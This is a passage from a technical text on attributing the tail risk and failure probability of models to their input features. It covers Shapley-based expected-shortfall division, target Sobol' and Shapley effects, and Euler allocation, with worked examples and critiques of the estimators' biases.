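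The scale $\beta$ and the shape $\xi$ come from a fit to the observed excesses, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail. Suppose 1% of outputs exceed 20, and the fit gives $\beta = 10$ and $\xi = 0.5$. The probability of exceeding 200 is then 0.01 × (1 + 9)⁻² = 0.0001. If $\xi$ were 0.3, the probability would be about 0.00002, five times smaller. A hundred excesses are often too few to distinguish the two shapes.

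Extrapolation assumes that the tail keeps the same regular shape beyond the data. Extrapolating an attribution also requires the causes to follow a stable pattern. Targino and colleagues mention an estimator of this type for two sources of loss. It assumes that large totals occur with large losses from the source in question. The three-feature model violates both assumptions. The next table divides the average severity of its worst cases between $x_1$ and the pair of faults.

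| Cases | Average severity | Due to $x_1$ | Due to the faults | Share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 11.9 | 9.9 | 2 | 83% |
| Worst 10% | 19.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Worst 1% | 105 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

An analyst who extended the shares from the worst half of cases to the worst 1% would blame the wrong feature.

The same thing can happen in smoother models. Monteiro and colleagues tracked the causes of failure in a twenty-input model as an adaptive sampler raised its threshold. The term $5x_{13}$ was a major cause in the first stages and had no effect in the last, while the inputs of the product $5x_3x_4$ became more important. Products of features tend to overtake single features far out in the tail. But these attributions describe each step from one threshold to the next, not the whole path from an ordinary input to a failure.

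### Checking the estimates

Repeating the whole procedure with new draws is the most informative check, because it includes every source of random error. The runs should start from different proposals if possible. Outlying runs should be examined and reported along with the median, since they may be the only sign of a missed route. In the example with $x_4$, twenty runs of 100 draws have an 85% chance of including at least one failure through $x_4$ alone, which the median run would not show.

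When new model runs would take too much compute, a bootstrap can estimate part of the error. It draws new samples of the same size from the existing cases, with replacement and with their weights attached, and recomputes the attribution for each sample. The results give an interval for each feature's share and another for its rank. In the three-feature model, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equally important, but a sample will usually place one slightly ahead of the other. If their order often changes between bootstrap samples, the report should call them tied. A bootstrap can't reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the original sample.

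The effective sample size shows whether a few cases dominate the average, but it should be calculated from the tail cases alone. With the 0.5 proposal, 1,000 draws have an effective size of about 370 for averages over all inputs and 250 for averages over the tail. A high value does not prove that the proposal found every route to failure. In the typical run that misses $x_4$, the roughly 81 tail cases have equal weights, so the effective size is as high as it can be.

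The analyst should also recompute the attribution at several thresholds around the chosen one. If the shares change steadily, as in the table above, the report should show the trend. If they change erratically, there are probably too few tail cases.

None of these checks measures bias that every run shares. Monteiro and colleagues estimated the distribution of the fire model's failures in three ways. The three sets of attributions were similar, but they differed from the reference values. Comparing the attributions with a slower, more direct estimate, either for a few features or at a less extreme threshold, can expose such a bias.

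## Dividing expected shortfall among features with Shapley values

The three-feature model has an expected shortfall of 105, and the next step is to divide this number among the features. Chen does so with the ordinary Shapley formula and a new value function. In SHAP, a set of features is worth the output to expect once their values in one row are known. Here, a set is worth the risk that remains when only those features vary:

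$$v(S) = \rho\bigl(f(X_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr).$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is any risk measure, such as expected shortfall or the standard deviation. The features in $S$ vary as they do in the data, and all the others stay at fixed baseline values $x'$. To find $v(S)$ from a sample, an analyst takes three steps:

1. In every row, replace the features outside $S$ with their baseline values.
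2. Run the model on the altered rows.
3. Compute the risk measure of the outputs.

The baseline represents a feature without randomness. In a portfolio, a baseline of zero turns an asset into a riskless holding that earns nothing. In the three-feature model, a baseline of zero means no nuisance and no faults. Changing the baseline can change how the expected shortfall is divided among the features.

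### The three-feature model in full

With a zero baseline, the 99% expected shortfall of each set is as follows.

| Features that vary | Output | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 10 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1$ | 10 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | $x_1$ | 10 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | $100\,x_2x_3$ | 100 |
| All three | $x_1 + 100\,x_2x_3$ | 105 |

The nuisance $x_1$ adds 5 in the two orders where it comes last and 10 in the other four, so its Shapley value is (2 × 5 + 4 × 10)/6 = 8.33. The fault $x_2$ adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before $x_3$. In the other three, it adds 100 if $x_1$ comes last and 95 if $x_1$ is already present, so its Shapley value is (100 + 95 + 95)/6 = 48.33. By symmetry, $x_3$ has the same value. The three attributions sum to 105, and the faults now rank far above the nuisance.

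The expected shortfall is 10 for $x_1$ alone and 100 for the pair of faults alone. For all three features together, it is 105 instead of 110, because $x_1$ is 10 in all of its own worst cases but in only half of the double faults. The Shapley formula assigns the 10 to $x_1$, splits the 100 between the faults, and subtracts the difference of 5 equally from all three features, or about 1.67 each.

Repairing $x_2$ so that it stays at 0 reduces expected shortfall from 105 to 10. This reduction is 95, so the attribution of 48.33 does not predict the improvement from a repair. Repairing $x_3$ instead, or repairing both, gives the same reduction because either repair alone prevents every double fault. An engineer with the budget for one repair should use these reductions, which are already in the table, rather than the attributions.

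The result also depends on what counts as a feature. If the analyst merges the two faults into one feature, $x_1$ gets 7.5 and the merged feature gets 97.5. The model and its tail are the same, but $x_1$ now comes last in half of the orders instead of a third, so it gets more of the saving. An analyst can treat the words, sentences or paragraphs of a text as features, so the report should state the grouping.

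### What the division guarantees

Chen proves that the method has three properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions sum to $\rho(f(X)) - \rho(f(x'))$, the risk of the model minus the risk of its constant output at the baseline.
- **Dummy.** A feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two features get the same attribution if they have the same baseline and are interchangeable both in the model and in the joint distribution of the inputs.

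By the dummy property, a feature that the model does not use gets zero attribution, even if it is strongly correlated with a cause of severe outputs or predicts real accidents very well. The method therefore explains the model, not the process that generated the data.

A feature can receive attribution under expected shortfall even if it never varies, because expected shortfall measures how high the tail is. Suppose every output includes a constant term of 5, with a baseline of 0. Expected shortfall attributes 5 to this term because it makes the worst cases 5 points worse. The standard deviation attributes nothing to it, just as a risk-free holding adds nothing to the standard deviation of a portfolio.

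There is also an upper bound for models that add up their features, such as portfolios. If the risk measure is subadditive and the baseline is zero, no feature gets more than its own separate risk:

$$\phi_i \le \rho(X_i).$$

Subadditivity means that adding $X_i$ to any group of features raises the risk by at most $\rho(X_i)$. The Shapley value is an average of such increases, so a feature's attribution can fall below its standalone risk $\rho(X_i)$ because of diversification but can never exceed it.

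The quantile lacks this guarantee, so a feature's share can exceed its separate risk. In the earlier example of two independent faults that each cause a loss of 100 with probability 0.9%, each fault gets 50 of the joint 99% quantile, although its own quantile is 0. With expected shortfall, each gets about 50, well below its separate 90. The bound is not guaranteed for products of features, whatever the risk measure. In the three-feature model, $x_2$ has an expected shortfall of 0 alone but gets 48.33.

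Attributions can be negative if a feature offsets the risk of others. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, tested this with simulated portfolios of five units with equal variances. In one portfolio, four units had correlations of +0.3 with each other and −0.3 with the fifth. The fifth unit's Shapley share of value-at-risk was 73% below an equal share, and it fell below zero when the negative correlation was stronger. Some banks need shares that are never negative, so Scaringi and Bianchetti propose either setting negative shares to zero or taking their absolute values, and then rescaling all shares to the correct total.

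Setting negative attributions to zero or taking their absolute values would be unhelpful for diagnosing a model. If a safety filter lowers the worst severities, its negative attribution correctly identifies it as protective. A zero would hide this, and an absolute value would make the filter look like a cause of harm. An alternative is to choose a value function that never falls when a feature joins a set. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) takes this approach for Shapley effects aimed at a quantile.

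### Why attributions of risk do not add across models

Ordinary SHAP values are linear in the model, so the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate values. Chen shows that an attribution of risk can't satisfy linearity, completeness and dummy all at once.

Take two assets with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$, and use the standard deviation as the risk measure. A model that returns only the first asset has risk $\sigma_1$. The second asset is a dummy there, so by completeness the first gets all of $\sigma_1$. In a model that returns only the second asset, that asset gets all of $\sigma_2$. If attributions were linear in the model, the portfolio of both assets would have attributions of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. But the risk of the portfolio is

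$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

which is smaller than $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2$ unless the assets are perfectly correlated. With standard deviations of 3 and 4 and no correlation, linearity requires the attributions to sum to 7, while completeness requires 5. The Shapley formula gives up linearity in the model and assigns 2 to the first asset and 3 to the second.

The formula remains linear in the value function, so the attributions for the average of the 97.5% and 99% expected shortfalls are the averages of the attributions for each. Chen concedes that even this linearity may not be strictly required for attributing risk, and keeps it mainly because it makes the formula more transparent. Without it, the other three properties do not determine a single answer. Euler allocation, which uses derivatives, also satisfies them in this example and assigns 1.8 and 3.2.

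When an ensemble averages the outputs of several models, an analyst can compute its SHAP values by averaging those of the models. To attribute the ensemble's expected shortfall, the analyst has to run the whole procedure on the ensemble itself, because the models' worst cases may occur in different rows.

### Averaging SHAP over the worst cases

Averaging ordinary SHAP values over the worst 1% of rows takes less computation. In the three-feature model, these rows are $(10,1,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ in equal numbers. The nuisance has SHAP values of +5 and −5, which average to 0, and each fault has a value of 49.5 in both, so the three averages sum to 99.

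The total is 99 because SHAP divides up each prediction's difference from the average prediction. Averaged over the worst 1% of rows, this difference is the expected shortfall minus the mean, or 105 − 6. The zero for $x_1$ means that the nuisance is no more common among the worst cases than elsewhere. This helps someone who wants to know what distinguishes severe outputs from ordinary ones, but it does not show that the nuisance adds nothing to the tail. The nuisance adds an average of 5 points to a double fault, the same as to any other output.

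Part of the gap between 0 and 8.33 comes from this subtraction of the mean. Because the Shapley formula is linear in the value function, we can subtract the mean from Chen's attributions too. With a zero baseline, the mean of 6 divides into 5, 0.5 and 0.5, and subtracting these shares leaves 3.33, 47.83 and 47.83. The new attributions also sum to 99, but the one for $x_1$ is still positive.

The remaining difference arises because the two methods use different worst cases. Tail-averaged SHAP always uses the full model's worst rows. Chen's method finds the worst 1% again for every set of features, so when $x_1$ varies and the faults are absent, the worst cases are those where $x_1$ is 10. The value of 8.33 therefore includes some risk that $x_1$ would cause if the faults did not exist. Someone who cares only about the system's current failures may reasonably prefer tail-averaged SHAP.

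Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, used a version of the cheaper method on a model that predicts hourly electricity demand in Texas. They flagged 142 extreme events in two years of test data and computed mean absolute SHAP separately for those events and for normal days. The rankings differed considerably:

| Feature | Rank on normal days | Rank in extreme events | Change in mean absolute SHAP |
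|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 3 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| Recent demand | 1 | 2 | Not given |
| Wind speed | 7 | 4 | 3.2 times |
| Hour of day | 2 | 5 | Not given |
| Precipitation | 8 | 6 | 2.7 times |

Wind and rain ranked near the bottom over all hours in the full test set. But the table does not show that they raise extreme demand, because absolute values discard the direction of each effect. In the three-feature model, averaging absolute values over the worst rows gives $x_1$ a score of 5 instead of 0. The extremes can also include unusually low demand, because Abubakkar and colleagues flagged hours when actual demand was far from its recent median in either direction. Resampling the background data that SHAP uses for absent features barely changed the overall ranking, but this does not show whether another 142 events would give the same order.

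### Chen's experiments

Chen applied the method to three financial problems. The first involved a portfolio of five stocks, weighted to minimize the average loss on the worst 5% of days in 2023. The table shows each stock's separate expected shortfall and the amount it would contribute if diversification had no effect.

| Stock | Weight | Expected shortfall alone | Weight × expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
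| Microsoft | 42% | 3.0% | 1.26% |
| JPMorgan | 30% | 3.1% | 0.93% |
| Pfizer | 19% | 3.8% | 0.72% |
| Netflix | 8.3% | 4.3% | 0.36% |
| Tesla | 0.33% | 6.9% | 0.02% |

The last column sums to about 3.3%, while the portfolio's expected shortfall is 1.9%, so diversification removes roughly two-fifths of the risk. Microsoft's attribution fell furthest below its separate amount, which Chen considers sensible because Microsoft has the largest weight. No stock's attribution exceeds its separate amount, but this is weak evidence for the method because the bound for sums guarantees it.

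The next test used a nonlinear model. Chen trained small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 ReLU units, on data from 2011 to 2018 to predict the daily returns of Tesla and Google from the returns of 12 industries. The attribution covered the worst 5% of days in 2023. Because industry returns can't fully explain a company's returns, Chen added the residual as a thirteenth feature.

Tesla's largest industry exposure was to consumer durables, followed by manufacturing, technology and finance. Google was much more exposed to technology than Tesla. Google's largest contribution came from the residual, which Chen attributes to risks specific to the company, such as the stock's fall of more than 9% in October 2023 after disappointing cloud earnings. However, the residual also contains the network's errors. Chen says the network could be improved, and a better one might move some of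 this risk to the industries. A large residual therefore shows that the listed features leave much of the tail unexplained, but it doesn't show how much of that is company-specific risk and how much is network error.

The last problem concerned a call option on the S&P 500, a contract that pays the amount by which the index exceeds a fixed price. At the end of 2008, the index stood at about 890, and the option had a fixed price of 800 and one month to run. Chen used a standard pricing formula to revalue it under market conditions from each day of 2008, with the year-end market as the baseline. The option's value had a standard deviation of 19.6, made up of 13.8 from the index, 5.7 from volatility and 0.1 from the interest rate.

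An options trader would expect this order, but the 5.7 is harder to interpret. The scenarios are meant to represent possible changes by the next day, and they use one-day changes for the index. But for volatility and the interest rate, they use levels from earlier in the year, which can be far from the year-end values. Volatility's share therefore reflects a whole year of movement and is probably too large for a one-day risk. The test also uses the standard deviation, so it gives little information about the tail.

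Chen judged all three results by whether they agreed with financial knowledge. None of the problems has a known true attribution, so the tests can reveal an absurd answer but can't distinguish between two plausible ones. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) later used the same kind of baseline for financial text and again judged the results by domain knowledge.

### Explaining a stressed value-at-risk

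A method can apply SHAP to a risk measure without dividing the risk among its random causes. *SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) uses SHAP to explain a bank's stressed value-at-risk, its value-at-risk under an imposed crisis. A statistical model predicts a mean return and a standard deviation for each of seven stock indices, and a formula turns these 14 numbers into a single value-at-risk. SHAP then divides the difference between this value and the one before the crisis among the 14 numbers, which are its features.

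The features here are parameters of a distribution, not quantities that vary from case to case. Applied to the three-feature model, the method explains why expected shortfall rises from 33.75 to 105 when the probability of each fault goes from 0.05 to 0.1. It divides the increase of 71.25 equally between the two probabilities, and $x_1$ gets nothing because its distribution has not changed. This method explains a change in risk between two situations, whereas Chen's method divides the risk in one situation.

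Vadrevu tested three scenarios: a war in West Asia, a climate crisis and the collapse of an AI bubble. In each, the predicted means accounted for more of the change in expected shortfall than the predicted standard deviations did. Vadrevu concludes that in such cases a bank should reduce its positions instead of hedging against volatility. But the scenarios force the indices down by as much as 45% over a year, which partly explains the large effects of the means. The result also covers only the change from the pre-crisis level, and volatility could still account for most of the level itself.

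The main test was whether the indices with the largest imposed losses had the largest attributions. Vadrevu reports that all three scenarios passed, but the war scenario did not. The mean of the EURO STOXX 50 was the main driver in that scenario, even though the index fell by 40% and Hong Kong's Hang Seng fell by 45%. This attribution could still be correct if the portfolio is more sensitive to European shares.

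### Sampling orders to reduce the cost

Dividing the risk measure exactly among $m$ features requires computing it for $2^m$ sets of features. Scaringi and Bianchetti timed the calculation for value-at-risk with 10,000 scenarios on an ordinary laptop processor. It took about 10 seconds for ten units and 6 hours for twenty, and they estimated that it would take 43 days for twenty-seven.

The usual remedy is to sample feature orders at random. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), this approach performs close to the state of the art. Each order starts with no features and ends with all of them, so the attributions sum to the correct total after even one order. Checking the total therefore doesn't show whether the individual attributions have converged.

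Sampling each order together with its reverse reduces the error in the shares. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one such pair gives the exact shares if the value function has no interactions among three or more features. For the SHAP values of the row $(10,1,1)$, the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ gives 5, 9 and 90, and the reverse order gives 5, 90 and 9. These average to the exact values of 5, 49.5 and 49.5.

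The same pair of orders does not give exact values for expected shortfall. The first order gives 10, 0 and 95, the reverse gives 5, 100 and 0, and the average is 7.5, 50 and 47.5 instead of the exact 8.33, 48.33 and 48.33. The model contains only a product of two features, but the saving of 5 appears only when all three vary. So a tail measure can create interactions that the model does not have, and more pairs are then needed. Scaringi and Bianchetti used 5,000 pairs for a portfolio of twenty identical, independent units. By symmetry, each unit's true share is 0.52, and the estimates came close to it.

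For a portfolio, the analyst can store each unit's loss in every scenario and add these up to get the loss of any set. A general model has to be run again for every set. With twenty features, 738 sampled orders and 10,000 rows, this takes about 140 million runs, which is feasible for many models but would be very expensive for a large language model.

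## Attributing the probability of crossing a threshold

Expected shortfall depends on how severe the worst outputs are, but sometimes all that matters is whether an output counts as a failure. Il Idrissi and colleagues use a target analysis to attribute failure to features. The failure indicator $I$ is 1 if $f(X) > t$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the failure probability $p$, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. They measure how much of this variance each set of features explains, then use the Shapley formula to divide the variance among the features.

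### Target Sobol' indices

Before we know any features, the chance of failure is $p$. Once we know the features in a set $S$, it becomes $P(I = 1 \mid X_S)$, which is higher for some inputs than for others. The more this probability varies, the more the set explains. The closed target Sobol' index expresses its variance as a share of the total:

$$v(S) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(P(I = 1 \mid X_S)\bigr)}{p(1-p)}.$$

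The index is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the set of all features, which together settle whether the output fails.

A closed index includes everything that the features in $S$ explain, separately or together. The target Sobol' index isolates their interaction by removing what the smaller sets explain:

$$T_S = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, v(R).$$

For two features, this is the closed index of the pair minus the closed index of each feature.

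In the three-feature model with a threshold of 50, $p$ is 0.01 and the variance $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099. The chance of failure is 0.1 if $x_2 = 1$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of this probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, so $x_2$ alone explains 0.0009/0.0099, or about 9%, of the total variance, as does $x_3$. Together they explain all of it, so their interaction accounts for the remaining 82% or so. The nuisance feature $x_1$ explains none of the variance, either alone or in combination with the others.

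If the features are independent, the target Sobol' indices are never negative and sum to one, so they can serve as shares. If the features are dependent, an index can be negative and so cannot be a share. For example, if the two faults always occur together, each explains all of the variance by itself, and their interaction index is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

### Target Shapley effects

The target Shapley effects are the Shapley values of $v$. They sum to one because $v$ is 0 for no features and 1 for all of them. They are never negative because an additional feature $i$ can only improve the prediction of failure:

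$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \frac{E\bigl[\bigl(P(I=1 \mid X_{S \cup \{i\}}) - P(I=1 \mid X_S)\bigr)^2\bigr]}{p(1-p)} \ge 0.$$

A Shapley value is an average of such increases. Neither argument requires the features to be independent, so the effects are still shares of the variance when the features are correlated.

In the three-feature model, $x_2$ adds 1/11 of the variance if it comes before $x_3$ and 10/11 if it comes after, so its share is 0.5. By symmetry, $x_3$ also gets 0.5, and $x_1$ gets 0. These shares don't divide up the failures, since every failure needs both faults.

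A single share per feature does not show how the features cause failure. A system that fails if either of two independent faults occurs, each with probability 0.5%, has a failure probability of about 1%, like the three-feature model, and each fault again gets a share of 0.5. But the interaction is only about 0.25% of the variance, and repairing one fault prevents half of the failures instead of all of them. The closed index of a single fault is 9% in the three-feature model and 50% in this system, so an analyst should report it with the Shapley effect to distinguish such cases.

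The shares also don't show whether a feature causes or prevents failures. A safety filter that prevents many failures gets a positive share, just as a fault that causes them does. Chen's attributions of expected shortfall, by contrast, can be negative for a protective feature.

Even the size of the interaction depends on how the analyst measures variation. Il Idrissi and colleagues also define a version that uses absolute rather than squared differences between probabilities. In the three-feature model, each fault alone then explains 91% instead of 9%, and the interaction becomes −82%. The Shapley shares are still 0, 0.5 and 0.5, but only because the two faults are symmetric.

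### Why rare failures involve more interaction

A feature can explain much of the variance on its own only if some of its values make failure likely. If $g$ is the highest failure probability that any value of feature $i$ produces, then

$$v(\{i\}) \le \frac{g - p}{1 - p}.$$

For $x_2$, $g$ is 0.1 and the limit is 0.09/0.99, which is the 9% above. When failure requires several unusual values at once, no single value makes it likely, and interactions account for most of the variance.

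Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of three independent standard normal variables. The model has no interactions, but the indicator does, because whether one variable pushes the sum over the threshold depends on the other two. The table shows how the indicator's variance splits at two thresholds.

| Failure probability | Single features | Pairs | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
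| 50% | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 17% | 36% | 48% |

The target Shapley effects are one third each at every threshold, so they do not show this change.

Il Idrissi and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that all inputs tend to become influential as failure becomes rarer. If one fault is the only cause of failure and always causes it, that fault explains all of the variance, however rare it is. The Shapley formula also divides an interaction only among the features that take part in it. In tests by Demange-Chryst and colleagues, one input of the beam had a reference share of only 0.1%, and one input of the forest-fire model, where failures are much rarer, had 0.3%.

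### Two estimators

If the model is available, Il Idrissi and colleagues estimate the shares by plain Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Draw $N$ inputs, run the model on them, and estimate $p$.
2. For each set $S$, draw $N_v$ combinations of values for the features in $S$.
3. For each combination, draw the other features $N_p$ times from their distribution given those values. Run the model on each draw and record the proportion of failures.
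4. Divide the variance of these proportions by the estimate of $p(1-p)$. The result estimates $v(S)$.
5. Apply the Shapley formula.

If only a sample of $N$ inputs and outputs is available, they use nearest neighbours instead:

1. For each set $S$ and each row, find the $N_s$ rows that are closest to it in the features outside $S$.
2. Calculate the variance of the failure indicator among those rows.
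3. Average this variance over all rows and divide by the estimate of $p(1-p)$.
4. Apply the Shapley formula.

The nearest-neighbour procedure estimates the variance that remains when the features outside $S$ are fixed. This value function differs from $v$ but has the same Shapley values. The last column below gives the number of model calls for six features with $N$ = 10,000, $N_v$ = 1,000 and $N_p$ = 3.

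| Procedure | Model calls for $d$ features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, all orders | $N + d!\,(d-1)N_vN_p$ | 10.8 million |
| Monte Carlo, each set once | $N + (2^d-2)N_vN_p$ | 196,000 |
| Monte Carlo, $m$ random orders | $N + m(d-1)N_vN_p$ | 160,000 for $m$ = 10 |
| Nearest neighbours | $N$ | 10,000 |

Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the Monte Carlo estimator as unbiased, but Demange-Chryst and colleagues note that the natural two-level estimator of this kind is biased. The proportion of failures among a few draws varies by chance, even if the features in $S$ have no effect. With three draws, a useless set appears to explain about a third of the variance. After the Shapley formula, each estimated share is on average

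$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N_p}\right)\phi_i + \frac{1}{N_p}\cdot\frac{1}{d},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the true share. The bias therefore pulls every share towards an equal share of $1/d$. With six features and three draws, a feature with no influence gets 5.6%. Estimating the remaining variance, as the nearest-neighbour procedure does, avoids this bias if the draws come from the correct conditional distributions.

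Nearest neighbours introduce their own bias. The closest rows still differ in the features that are supposed to be fixed, so their outputs vary too much, and the procedure attributes the extra variation to the set $S$. If the neighbours were no better than random rows, every set would appear to explain all the variation, and each feature would get exactly $1/d$. According to Demange-Chryst and colleagues, neighbours match less closely when there are more inputs and when failures lie in a sparse part of the sample. Importance sampling helps by placing more draws in that part.

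### The flood model

Il Idrissi and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour procedure to a simplified river. The model computes the water depth as

$$h = \left(\frac{Q}{B K_s \sqrt{(Z_m - Z_v)/L}}\right)^{3/5},$$

from the flow rate $Q$, the friction coefficient $K_s$, the width $B$ and length $L$ of the river, and its upstream and downstream levels $Z_m$ and $Z_v$. The river floods if $Z_v + h$ exceeds a dyke height of 54.5 metres, which happens with probability 0.0045. The inputs are correlated in three pairs: flow with friction, upstream with downstream level, and length with width.

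Each estimate used 200,000 samples, about 900 of which were floods, and two neighbours per row. Over 300 repetitions, the shares were 24.3% for flow rate, 22.6% for friction, 16.7% for downstream level and around 12% for each of the other three inputs. Chastaing and colleagues had earlier used a variance-based analysis and found that flow rate and downstream level were the main influences on the water level itself. Friction therefore seems to matter more for floods than for ordinary water levels.

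The true share of the length should be close to zero, so nearly all of its 12% must be estimation error. Il Idrissi and colleagues instead attribute the non-negligible shares of the three minor inputs to the interactions that the indicator creates, but the formula for the depth makes this hard to believe. In water 4.5 metres deep, moving one input from its central value to the end of its range changes the depth by up to about 30 cm for the upstream level, 5 cm for the width and 3 mm for the length, yet all three have about the same share. The length can affect whether the river floods only when the water is within millimetres of the top of the dyke. It also has a correlation of 0.3 with the width, but the width itself has only a small effect.

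A bias towards one sixth, or 16.7%, would produce this pattern. If the true share of the length is zero and the bias moves all six shares towards one sixth by the same proportion, the corrected shares are about 44% for flow rate, 38% for friction and 17% for downstream level. These figures are only illustrative, since the bias differs between sets of features, but they show that the ranking of the main inputs may be right even if their shares are far too close together. The repetitions could not reveal the bias because every run had the same one, so the shares varied by only about one percentage point between runs.

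The same doubt applies to a second case, a model of the French COVID-19 epidemic with 20 independent inputs. Failure means that the peak number of intensive-care patients exceeds the number of beds. As the threshold rose from 5,000 to 200,000 beds, failures fell from 58.1% to 2.2% of runs. The share of the most important input, the date when lockdown took effect, fell from more than 50% towards one twentieth, and the other shares rose towards the same value. Il Idrissi and colleagues again attribute this to interaction, which probably accounts for part of the change. But at the highest threshold, the sample of 5,000 runs contained only about 110 failures, and poor neighbours would also push all 20 shares towards one twentieth. Running the unbiased form of the Monte Carlo procedure at a single high threshold would help separate the two explanations.

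### Inputs that the model never uses

A target Shapley effect can be positive for an input that does not appear in the model and therefore cannot change its output. Il Idrissi and colleagues show this with the model $x_1 + 6x_2 + 4x_3$ and a fourth input that is correlated with $x_2$. The fourth input's share grows as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

The effect can be large in the three-feature model. Suppose a warning light comes on exactly when $x_2 = 1$, and an analyst includes the light as a fourth feature. In any order, whichever of $x_2$ and the light comes second adds nothing. The shares change from 0.5 for each fault to 0.18 for $x_2$, 0.18 for the light and 0.64 for $x_3$. The system still fails in the same cases, but $x_3$ now appears 3.5 times as important as $x_2$.

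Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, treat this behaviour as a defect and note that it is known as "Shapley's joke". They are concerned with an engineer who wants to simplify a model by holding unimportant inputs constant. A share of zero still identifies an input that the engineer can safely fix, but a positive share doesn't show that fixing the input would change anything. The warning light, for example, has a positive share, but disconnecting it would not prevent any failures.

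For prediction, however, the light should get a share of the attribution. An operator who can't observe the fault directly can learn from the light that the chance of failure is 10% instead of zero, just as they would by observing $x_2$. The value function $v$ measures how informative a feature is about failure, and the light is as informative as the fault. The result is misleading only if the reader takes it as a list of causes. Chen's value function gives the light zero because it replaces inputs and reruns the model. Every Shapley method requires a choice between these two ways of removing a feature.

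Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend checking the correlations and excluding unused inputs before the analysis. This is easy when the equations are known but harder for a black-box model. Herin and colleagues instead change the rule that divides the variance. Their proportional marginal effects use proportional values, an alternative to Shapley values from game theory, and can identify an unused input even if it is correlated with inputs that the model uses. They developed the rule for the variance of the output. The rule can't identify an unused input that is a perfect copy of a used one, such as the warning light, because $v$ is the same for the light and the fault.

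### Shapley effects for a quantile

A similar method divides variation around a quantile instead of variation in the failure indicator. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* starts from a contrast function, which measures how far an output $y$ lies from a candidate value $\theta$:

$$\psi_\alpha(y, \theta) = (y - \theta)\bigl(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{y \le \theta\}\bigr).$$

This is the same loss used to train a network to predict a quantile. Its average is smallest when $\theta$ is the quantile at level $\alpha$, just as the average squared difference is smallest when $\theta$ is the mean.

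Simpler indices compare the contrast before and after one feature becomes known, but they can fail as shares. For the product of two independent exponential variables, the separate effects sum to more than one at levels above about 96%. Shapley values avoid this problem but need a value function. One candidate measures how far the quantile moves when the features in $S$ become known. The other, which the paper adopts, measures the contrast that remains when all features outside $S$ are known:

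$$c(S) = E\bigl[\psi_\alpha\bigl(Y,\, q_\alpha(Y \mid X_{N \setminus S})\bigr)\bigr].$$

The paper uses $c(S)$ because its value provably never falls when a feature is added to $S$, a property the paper does not prove for the first candidate. If variance replaced the quantile contrast, the two candidates would give the same Shapley values.

Despite the name, these effects do not divide the quantile itself. The total contrast is

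$$E\bigl[\psi_\alpha(Y, q_\alpha)\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\bigl(ES_\alpha - E[Y]\bigr),$$

so they divide the distance between expected shortfall and the mean. In the three-feature model at the 99% level, this distance is 99, and the shares are 3.4% for $x_1$ and 48.3% for each fault. In points of severity, these are 3.33, 47.83 and 47.83, the same as Chen's attributions after subtracting the mean.

An input's share can depend heavily on the level. For the exponential of the sum of two independent normal inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the more variable input has a share of 58% at the 20% level and 81% at the 99% level. For the sum itself, that input's share is 72% at every level. The paper derives these values from formulas for normal inputs and leaves an estimation algorithm for other models to future work.

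## Dividing tail risk with gradients

Shapley values measure how the risk changes when a whole feature is added or removed, while gradient methods measure how fast it changes as a feature grows slightly. Gradient methods are easiest to understand using the example of a bank, whose total loss is the sum of the losses from separate positions and which can make each position larger or smaller.

### Euler allocation for a sum of losses

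Let the total loss be $Y = X_1 + \dots + X_n$, and write

$$r(u) = \rho(u_1X_1 + \dots + u_nX_n)$$

for the risk when component $i$ has size $u_i$. In the present portfolio, every size is 1. Expected shortfall, the quantile and the standard deviation all scale with position size, so doubling every position doubles the risk. In general, $r(hu) = h\,r(u)$ for any positive $h$. If we differentiate both sides with respect to $h$ and then set $h = 1$, we get Euler's theorem:

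$$\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial u_i} = r(u).$$

The derivatives, weighted by size, sum to the risk. Euler allocation therefore gives component $i$ the share $u_i\,\partial r/\partial u_i$.

For expected shortfall, the share has a simple form. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, gives it as the component's average loss in the tail:

$$E[X_i \mid Y \ge q_\alpha].$$

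To see why, suppose that component $i$ grows by 1%. The total loss in each tail case rises by 1% of $X_i$, so the tail average rises by 1% of the average of $X_i$ over those cases. Some cases may enter the tail while others leave it, but their total losses are all close to the cut-off, so exchanging them hardly changes the average. The formula requires the total loss to have a smooth distribution.

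$X_i$'s share of the quantile $q_\alpha$ is $E[X_i \mid Y = q_\alpha]$. This is harder to estimate than its share of expected shortfall because a sample has hardly any cases exactly at the quantile. Tasche averages over nearby cases, giving more weight to those closest to the quantile. For expected shortfall, averaging over the observed tail cases is enough, although the result can still be very volatile in small samples.

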